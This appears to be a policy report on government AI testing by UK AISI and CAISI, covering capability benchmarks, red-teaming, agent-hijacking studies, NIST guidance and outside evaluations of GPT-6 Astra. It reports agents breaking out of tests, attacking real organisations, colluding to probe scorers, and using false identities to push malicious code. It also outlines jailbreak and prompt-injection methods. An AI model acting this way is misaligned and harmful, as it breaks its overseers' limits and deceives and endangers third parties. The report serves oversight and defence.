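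UK AISI had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. Success rates on it already don't distinguish the two Astra models, but the models still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per successful run, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

Runs this long are hard to fit into a short access period. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. Twelve runs of median length would have taken almost eight days back to back, so the institute must have run several copies of the network at once.

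### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models cover a wider range of abilities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the centre to assess them.

| Published | Chinese models | Compared with | Main capability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
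| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 and earlier DeepSeek models | 40.0% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | 32% on a test of writing exploits, against 24% for GLM-5.2 |

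The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks and also tested security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%. Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models rather than the company's online service. That is the right way to test models anyone can download, but the result may not apply to DeepSeek's app, which could have extra filters.

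The announcement was openly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. An agency has a conflict of interest if it must both show that American products are winning and measure how they compare. But CAISI's later results don't all favour American companies. In December, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. In 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

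The V4 Pro evaluation is the best documented of the four. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, used the same scaffold and token limits for every model, and included questions that developers could not have seen. It then combined the scores into a single scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of 28. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds (10<sup>460/400</sup>). It should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

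The eight-month lag depends on which tests CAISI included. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put V4 Pro only about two months behind. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5. The gaps were more than 30 points on the other three, which cover hacking, abstract reasoning and translating software between programming languages. Hacking counted for a fifth of the total, although CAISI had only one benchmark for it and estimated V4 Pro's score from part of that benchmark. The software benchmark is private. The 28-point margin doesn't include uncertainty about what to test.

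The measured lag can differ between tests of the same model. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. On The Last Ones, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older. UK AISI considers the result from its simulated networks weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched it and four days before its weights were due for release, early enough to warn people before anyone could download the model. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the agencies could run, so CAISI based its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and the estimate has an unusually wide uncertainty interval.

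### Joint tests and small differences in set-up

The international network of testing institutes has run joint exercises to find out whether different governments get the same result from the same model. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages and whether it invented facts when answering from a document. They found that small differences in method affected the results. A later exercise repeated safety tests in ten languages.

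In 2025, members tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and UK AISI leading the work on hacking. They used the exercise to improve their methods and did not try to rank the models. When testing agents, testers can disagree about more settings, such as which tools to provide and how many steps to allow.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI measured 63.0%. This 12-point gap is larger than many of the differences between competing models. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffold and token budget. Institutes that want to compare results should therefore exchange their full settings and a few logs as well as their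 scores. Shared software such as Inspect makes this easier.

### Keeping agents inside the test

In 2026, agents in several hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. This was a much more serious form of the scorer problem CAISI had found in its logs.

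Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Misconfigured test environments caused the breaches. The private evaluator Irregular made a similar mistake with OpenAI's models. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, according to OpenAI (2026). The fictional target in one test also shared its name with a real website, which the model attacked.

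In late July, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented such harm.

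UK AISI gives several causes. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. The instructions also listed the networks that agents could attack, but didn't cover what they could do on the open internet. Nobody was watching the runs live, so the security team didn't notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July, until a general alarm flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Containing it then took about an hour. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute also couldn't tell whether the agents always knew that they were dealing with real people.

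The two Sol actions came from one run, so the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, because one agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The Sol agent also used a login token that another company's agent had left behind. The Wilson interval assumes that runs are independent, so a containment failure that lets them influence each other can make the measurement unreliable as well as cause harm.

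UK AISI stopped the related tests, began auditing earlier ones and planned an independent review by METR. It now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access, and it is adding live monitoring that can block an action. OpenAI began reviewing how it approves outside tests with internet access or reduced safeguards. In August, Anthropic said that it had halted all external hacking evaluations, so public testers can also lose access to models when containment is poor.

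Disconnecting a test from the internet makes it less realistic and may lower the score, since an attacker could look things up. Testers can recover some of this realism by installing the tools in advance and keeping a local copy of the software agents are likely to need. Running the test offline also stops agents from finding published answers. UK AISI ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models separately, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, and the Astra models still completed it. The institute's review had missed the router error, but without an internet connection, the extra access let the models reach only other parts of the simulation.

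## Red-teaming and the guidance written for it

UK AISI often tests a model's hacking ability with the developer's filters switched off, whereas a red team that tests safeguards leaves the filters on and tries to get past them. UK AISI's red team has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has reported on, although the best protected now take its experts hours instead of minutes. Biden's order required NIST to write red-teaming guidelines by July 2024, but NIST's main document in response was still a draft two years later.

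### How a red-team exercise works

A red team starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what resources they have. A filter may stop a student with a paid account and some knowledge of biology but not a foreign intelligence service. The threat model also sets the scope of the test. If a filter is meant to block help with biological weapons, an insulting answer doesn't count as a failure.

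The team and the developer then agree who will attack and with what access. Real attackers have only the public product, but government red teams usually get more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what UK AISI received for its work on biological misuse: unreleased versions of the filters, models that don't refuse requests, the company's internal rules, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A tester who can see which filter stopped her can concentrate on it, so she may cover in a few weeks what would take an outsider much longer. But she will also find some faults that an ordinary criminal probably wouldn't.

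They also have to agree on how much staff, time and computing the team can use. If the team finds nothing, a reader needs to know whether it looked for an afternoon or for two months.

Getting one forbidden answer is a weak measure of success, because making a weapon takes many steps and the model may refuse to help with the next one. UK AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on a wide range of malicious requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of one of UK AISI's red teams, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information. Accuracy matters because some tricks confuse the model so badly that it complies but its answer is nonsense. UK AISI therefore compares the answers with those of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards.

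After a successful attack, the team privately sends the developer the steps to reproduce it. The developer can block that one attack or redesign the part that failed. A redesign takes longer but may stop related attacks too. The team then attacks the new version, starting with variations on the old method, because a quick fix may block only the exact wording the team reported. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle from May to August 2025 and met about once a week.

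A capability test uses fixed tasks, so an agency can run them on next year's model and compare the scores. Reusing last year's attacks doesn't work well for testing safeguards, because the developer will have blocked them.

Developers probably find red-teaming easier to accept than tests for capabilities such as hacking, because a red-team report gives their engineers a list of faults to fix, while a model's hacking ability is hard to remove.

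### Hijacking agents

In agent hijacking, a third party attacks the user through the model, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user attacks the model's safeguards. The hijacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and an agent that reads it while doing a legitimate task may follow them. This weakness is hard to remove because current agents receive their instructions and the material they work on as one combined text.

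CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent came across data containing an attack while doing a harmless task for its user. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

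The model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version of Sonnet, and the strongest of them worked 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then held a red-teaming exercise to develop attacks specifically for this model. They wrote the attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured the results on the others, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings, for travel, banking and the messaging program Slack.

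A tester who used only the old attacks would have reported that the new model was fairly secure. The low score was correct for those attacks, but criminals can invent new ones.

CAISI also measured how repeated attempts change the results. It chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. With one attempt, the average success rate was 57%. With 25 attempts, it was 80%. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance each time, almost all would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some must have been much harder than the average suggests. Repetition matters most for attacks that rarely work:

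- an attack with a 5% chance succeeds at least once in 25 attempts 72% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>25</sup>)
- an attack with a 1% chance does so 22% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>25</sup>)

An attacker who can email thousands of people doesn't need a high success rate. CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately, because an average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand. These percentages come from testing one model, released in October 2024, in a simulation, so they are poor estimates for agents in use now.

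About a year later, CAISI and UK AISI helped analyse a much larger public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

The competition averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, so even a model on which attacks succeeded once in a thousand attempts would almost certainly have failed at least once. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse, so an agency with limited time could develop its attacks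 on the most resistant model and then try them on the rest.

### Government red teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security faults in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two, and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI needed specialists in both ordinary computer security and language models to find this attack, because it depended on both the security faults and the hijacking.

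UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the filters. Others concerned flaws in the finished product's setup that let harmful text pass in or out unchecked, which a test of the model alone would have missed. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were much stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

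Anthropic gave both agencies several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen conversations for jailbreaks and harmful content. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could start with an unprotected model and add defences one at a time. They could also see the score a classifier gave to each attempt, which an attacker can use to check whether a change in wording has helped. The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure its defences instead of just blocking that one attack. The testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one.

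Nearly all of these details come from the companies. The agencies' accounts, a short statement from CAISI (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, mostly refer readers to the two company posts. The companies had good reason to describe faults they had already fixed, and neither said how many remained. The accounts are strong evidence that government testers can find serious problems and get them fixed quickly, but much weaker evidence about how secure the products were afterwards.

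### How long safeguards hold out

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the earlier model, because a publicly known attack still worked, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required a new attack. The table also includes figures from Davies's talk.

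| What the team compared | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

Most of the difference seems to depend on how much work the company has put into its defences. In data from an earlier Gray Swan competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Companies have concentrated on biological misuse, where fewer legitimate users need the blocked answers, so a filter can be strict without annoying many people. A news headline that somebody jailbroke a model in minutes and a system card describing the same model's very strong safeguards can both be accurate.

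Davies calls time a rough measure, and a simple calculation shows how rough. Suppose a team has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of searching, and each published time comes from one search. The 95% interval for the true ratio between two models then runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39:

- 7 hours against 10 minutes is a ratio of 42, with an interval of about 1.1 to 1,600
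- 5 hours against 30 minutes is a ratio of 10, with an interval of about 0.3 to 390

On this assumption, the six-month improvement is barely distinguishable from luck, and the difference between companies can't be distinguished from it. The better evidence of progress is that a known attack beat the earlier model, while beating the later one took a new method. UK AISI could make the figures more reliable by having several teams attack each model separately, but that would take more time from people who are hard to hire.

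More recent results suggest that developers have improved their defences against hacking requests too, though not enough to stop experts. In 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI blocked the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

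Safeguards that experts can defeat in seven hours are still worth having, because a novice would probably need far longer and might have several accounts banned along the way. Safeguards also give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. That time is limited because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply train away its refusals and run it without filters.

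### What NIST has written since the order

None of this work follows a common government procedure. NIST began preparing one soon after Biden signed the order, and NIST invited advice on it until 2 February 2024. The table shows the documents that have followed, all of which are voluntary.

| Document | Use to a tester | Latest version | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1, generative AI profile | Risks to test for and kinds of red team | July 2024 | Final |
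| AI 800-1, misuse risk | Measuring and reducing deliberate misuse | January 2025 | Second draft |
| AI 100-2, adversarial machine learning | Names and classes of attack and defence | March 2025 | Final |
| AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | Choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests | January 2026 | First draft |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Security, identity and compatibility of agents | Consultations in early 2026 | In progress |
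| Practices for control incidents | Containing agents during training and tests | October 2026 | Published |

AI 600-1 is a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and covers 12 risks, from false information to help with weapons. NIST finished it on the order's 270-day deadline, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It advises organisations to red-team their systems for problems such as hijacking, theft of the model and help with cyber attacks. It also distinguishes between red teams of ordinary users, experts, a mixture of both, and people working with AI. Much of the document is about management, and Tech Policy Press gives the examples of adopting policies against illegal sexual images and making sure that staff can shut a system down. A company could use it to decide what to test, but would have to work out the procedure itself.

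AI 800-1 is the closest thing to the red-teaming guidelines Biden ordered. The Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* presents it as a response to that part of the order. In the draft, NIST advises developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, test whether the model has the abilities those people would need, and have red teams try to defeat the safeguards. NIST published the first version in July 2024. NIST says that after receiving comments from more than 70 experts, it issued a second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), with a new appendix on evaluating models.

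That draft came out days before Trump cancelled the order, and comments closed on 15 March 2025. A March 2026 note in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still describes the second draft as current, and no final version seems to have appeared since. NIST hasn't explained the delay, but the change of administration is a likely reason, because the new leadership wanted the centre to focus on security and American competitiveness, and the draft still has the old institute's name on its cover.

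AI 100-2 gives testers a common vocabulary. NIST sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control. Poisoning, for instance, means corrupting the data a model learns from, and the method behind agent hijacking is called indirect prompt injection. A red team can use the list to check that it hasn't missed a class of attack, but the list doesn't cover how long to spend on each or when to stop.

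CAISI's draft of AI 800-2 is mainly about measuring capabilities, though some of its advice would also improve a red-team report. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, set up the test so that comparisons are fair, and report enough detail for others to interpret the results. CAISI said in January 2026 that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the first draft in its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That document doesn't cover red-teaming, although several of the network's member institutes do it.

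CAISI's work on agents has produced more consultations than finished rules. In January 2026, it requested information on agent security through a notice in the Federal Register (2026) that cites its hijacking research. Developers were already limiting agents to the data and tools they need, a long-established rule in computer security. They were also trying newer methods, such as training models to prioritize their developer's instructions over text found on a website. The AI Agent Standards Initiative also covers how agents prove their identity and work with other software, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The initiative accepted comments into April.

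On 16 October, after the summer's accidents, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for cases in which AI agents break their operator's limits during training or tests. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies also recommend red-teaming the controls before relying on them, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. This is the closest the government has come to finished red-teaming guidance for frontier developers, but it covers the controls around a test rather than the safeguards on a product.

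NIST has finished its lists of risks and attacks but not its advice on measuring misuse. None of the finished documents sets a minimum effort for a red team or a common definition of a successful jailbreak.

### Guidance, standards and law

NIST's documents are voluntary guidance. The agency writes a text, usually invites comments and decides what to change. An organisation's claim to follow AI 600-1 is hard to check because the profile contains hundreds of suggestions and each organisation can choose among them.

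A consensus standard comes from a committee whose members, often national standards bodies or companies, negotiate the text and vote on it. It is normally voluntary too, but it can contain firm requirements. An auditor can then check whether a company meets them, and a buyer can write the standard into a contract.

A legal requirement binds everyone it covers, and breaking it carries a penalty. Laws often incorporate the other two kinds of document. Biden's order would have done this by requiring developers to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. If the order had survived and NIST had finished the guidelines, a voluntary document would have had legal consequences.

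No finished international standard for AI red-teaming appears to exist. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, registered a project for one in April 2025. According to the ISO/IEC description, it will cover definitions, ways to identify risks and routes of attack, and methods for planning and carrying out an exercise. It will be a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses when a subject is still developing. DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a project in August 2026 in its entry *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. A related ISO/IEC project on the quality of text-generating systems, which includes red-teaming and builds on the first, has reached the stage of a working group's draft.

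Some published standards cover part of the subject. ISO/IEC (2025) issued a specification in November 2025 that applies ordinary software testing standards to AI. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, the European security standard ETSI EN 304 223 goes further by requiring security tests before release, including tests of how a system behaves under attack, and encouraging independent testing. HackerOne sells red-teaming services, so it has a reason to emphasise that part.

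Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial tests. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but nobody has finished writing standardised protocols for red-teaming. These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

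For now, companies can show that they meet their legal duties by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the code with the AI Office's support and published it in July 2025. Companies that don't sign it, such as Meta, have to show compliance in another way. The code will matter less once Europe has formal standards for the same duties.

The code's testing rules are more specific than anything NIST has finished. According to the international network, Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations to be valid within the test, valid in real conditions and reproducible. Red-teaming is listed among the suitable methods. Developers also have to examine whether people can get around their safeguards, use qualified evaluators and give them enough time, generally at least 20 business days. They normally have to bring in independent outside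 evaluators too, unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. But the code doesn't specify how many hours of attack a safeguard should withstand.

### Whether red-teaming can be standardised

The argument against a standard is that attackers adapt. CAISI's hijacking study is good evidence for this argument, because a model that the new attacks usually hijacked would have passed a standard based on the older ones.

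Davies says his team has responded with more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress. Standards committees also work slowly. The ISO project was 16 months old in August 2026. At the rate UK AISI measured that February, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about ten times longer in that time. Companies might also train their filters on the attacks in the standard and then advertise a certificate that means very little.

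This is a convincing argument against using a fixed list of attacks as the whole test, but such a list could still set a minimum. A product fails if an attack anyone can find online works on it, though resisting that attack doesn't rule out other weaknesses.

The argument is much weaker against a standard for how to run the exercise, which banks already have. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, important financial firms must let testers attack their live systems at least once every three years. The rules set the testers' qualifications, require at least 12 weeks of active attack, and make the bank write a plan to fix what the testers find. Criminals who attack banks adapt too, and the rules allow for that by leaving the choice of attack to the testers, who design new attacks for each bank based on the criminals most likely to target it.

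An AI standard could treat scope the same way, by requiring a report to name the exact product, settings and kinds of request that the team tested. This matters because, by UK AISI's figures, the same model resisted attacks for five hours on biology but ten minutes on other subjects.

Guidance could also specify how much effort a test should involve. Suppose again that a team has the same chance of success in every hour, and that it would need seven hours on average to break a certain product. It would find nothing in a two-hour test 75% of the time (e<sup>−2/7</sup>), but in a 21-hour test only 5% of the time (e<sup>−3</sup>). To claim that its product could withstand seven hours of expert attack on average, a company would therefore need about 21 hours of testing without a successful jailbreak.

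Reporting may be the easiest part of red-teaming to standardise. A common form could record the team's access, the hours spent, the number of attempts, the warnings those attempts set off, and whether the team retested the final version, without having to describe the attack. Readers could then see at once that nobody had confirmed that the last fix to GPT-5.5 worked.

Competence is harder to certify, because the field is young and people could earn a certificate by knowing last year's methods. A standard could still require a mixture of skills, such as the computer security and machine-learning experience that CAISI used in its attack on ChatGPT Agent. It could also require candidates to find hidden faults in a practice system, and to repeat the test every year.

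The adaptation argument does show that any such standard would need regular revision. Hours of human work are already a poorer measure of testing effort than they were, because the government teams testing Anthropic's systems used a program to refine their jailbreaks, and CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find that agent's own faults. A minimum set only in human hours could soon be far too low, so the standard would also have to count the computing used.

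The Hacking Policy Council, a security industry group, raised a separate objection that better testing procedures would not resolve. While NIST was planning its guidelines, the Council told it that testing should be only one part of a security programme, alongside risk assessment, handling of reported faults and plans for responding to incidents. A company could pass a demanding red-team test and still have nobody available to fix a jailbreak that an outsider reports a month later.

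## How public testing compares with testing by developers and private evaluators

Developers do most of the testing of their own models. They also give access to private evaluators, including the non-profit METR, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI systems) and the companies Irregular and Scale. The public agencies CAISI and UK AISI are usually two of several groups testing a model. They have less access than the developer and far less computing power, but UK AISI still found behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the company's own test had missed.

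### What each kind of tester can do

| | Developers | Private evaluators | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Complete, including training data and records of real use | What the developer grants | What the developer grants, except where the EU uses its legal powers |
| Computing | By far the most | Little, some of it supplied by developers | Limited by public budgets |
| Time before release | All of training | Days or weeks | Days or weeks |
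| Hazards covered | The widest range | Usually one or two specialities each | Mainly national security, plus loss of control at UK AISI |
| Classified knowledge | Little | Little, except at cleared contractors | The most |
| Independence | Judge their own product | Depend on developers for access and often for fees | No commercial stake, but exposed to politics |
| Freedom to publish | Choose what to release | Limited by contracts | Limited by agreements and by ministers or the White House |

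The difference in computing power is very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts one part of the company's automated search for jailbreaks at about 200,000 hours of work on an A100, a common AI chip. To do that in four weeks, a tester would need about 300 such chips running continuously. The figure covers only the model under attack, not the programs attacking it.

Developers also have records of how people use their models. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own programmers with Astra in place of the original model and flagged 34 cases (0.063%) of serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret login key without asking. At that rate, an outside tester who ran 500 similar tasks would see no such case about 73% of the time (0.99937<sup>500</sup>).

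Government testers don't seem to get much more time than private ones. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read its written reasoning on two of them. UK AISI also had limited time and didn't finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

The public bodies' clearest advantage is classified knowledge, which matters most in tests on nuclear weapons.

A developer has the most to lose from a bad result and also decides what counts as one. OpenAI set the danger thresholds for three new biology tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The thresholds may be sensible, but no outside body had to approve them. Astra stayed below the threshold on all three tests.

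Private evaluators are more independent, though a developer that dislikes their work can decline to invite them back. Their contracts can also limit what they publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to approve the text. Irregular did publish its own account of its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

Public bodies have no product to sell, but their governments can stop them from publishing their findings. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The ban was evidently not complete, because CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

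### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Its system card covers the company's own tests, on subjects from teen safety to hacking, and work by UK AISI, Apollo Research, Irregular, the biosecurity group SecureBio, Gray Swan and four unnamed red-teaming companies.

The most important disagreement was about whether Astra would attack computers outside its assigned task. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test for this. It took very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the software around them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it.

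UK AISI used a different test, simulating difficult hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the network, so no real system was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets. In some, it invented identities and made useful contributions to a software project so that the maintainers would trust it when it submitted malicious code. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra took malicious actions in only two of 500 runs.

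Both results can be correct. OpenAI tested for an accident similar to the one it had just had, while UK AISI based its test on other recent cases of models attacking public software projects. Outside testers are useful partly because they worry about different failures. UK AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and the institute didn't yet know how much this had affected Astra's behaviour.

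To its credit, OpenAI published this unflattering result, but the card gives no figure for the older model on the same test. UK AISI supplied one on 28 September. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's hacking filters off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This Astra figure is higher than the card's, probably because the set-up or the scoring differed. Astra therefore did worse than the older model on this test, although OpenAI's main claim about Astra's alignment was that it did better.

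The table compares the card's other results on similar subjects. The tests used different questions, so only large differences mean much.

| Subject | OpenAI's own result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in files and web pages | Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts | Gray Swan: an attack succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases |
| Harmful biology requests | 97.0–99.8% of responses were safe | SecureBio: Astra refused 82.9% |
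| Hacking well-protected software | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular: 86 of 226 challenges solved, none on a fully hardened target |
| Controlling its written reasoning on request | 60.9%, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI: 93%, against 48% |
| New jailbreaks | Found several and added defences | Four companies: none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria |
| Ability to do AI research | Below OpenAI's "High" threshold | No outside test |

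Gray Swan's figure looks much worse than OpenAI's partly because it allows repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan's figure is still worse than that, possibly because its attacks were better. On biology, SecureBio may have counted as harmful some requests that OpenAI's rules allow.

OpenAI's own tests found stronger hacking ability in Astra than tests by Irregular, an outside evaluator. OpenAI's staff gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and let it work on a browser for 29 hours, then on the official release for another 12. It produced a working attack from previously unknown flaws. Irregular also found serious new flaws, including one that would let a stranger read and change data in a widely used cloud database. But an official who saw only Irregular's results could have concluded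 that fully hardened software was still safe from Astra.

The jailbreak result is the hardest to interpret. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, whereas the four companies found none on Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. The safeguards may have improved a great deal, or the companies may have had less skill or time than UK AISI. OpenAI doesn't name the companies or say how many hours they spent, and the card doesn't describe any government test of Astra's safeguards.

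No outsider checked OpenAI's claim about AI research, even though a model that can speed up the development of its successors would make every other test outdated sooner. Only OpenAI has the unpublished research problems it used for part of that assessment. An outside tester could still watch the company run those tests, or ask it to set aside a few problems for a public body to test the model on.

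### CAISI's absence from the cards

Evidence from outside the developers' cards shows that they are a poor record of what CAISI does. Astra's card describes no test by CAISI, and Transformer had already found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, has separate sections on CAISI's biology and hacking tests, as well as sections on tests by UK AISI and Irregular. So CAISI was testing OpenAI's models in both fields a few months before the cards that Transformer examined were published. Transformer's count also covers vulnerabilities. A team that spent its time measuring how well a model could hack would have none to report, however good its work was.

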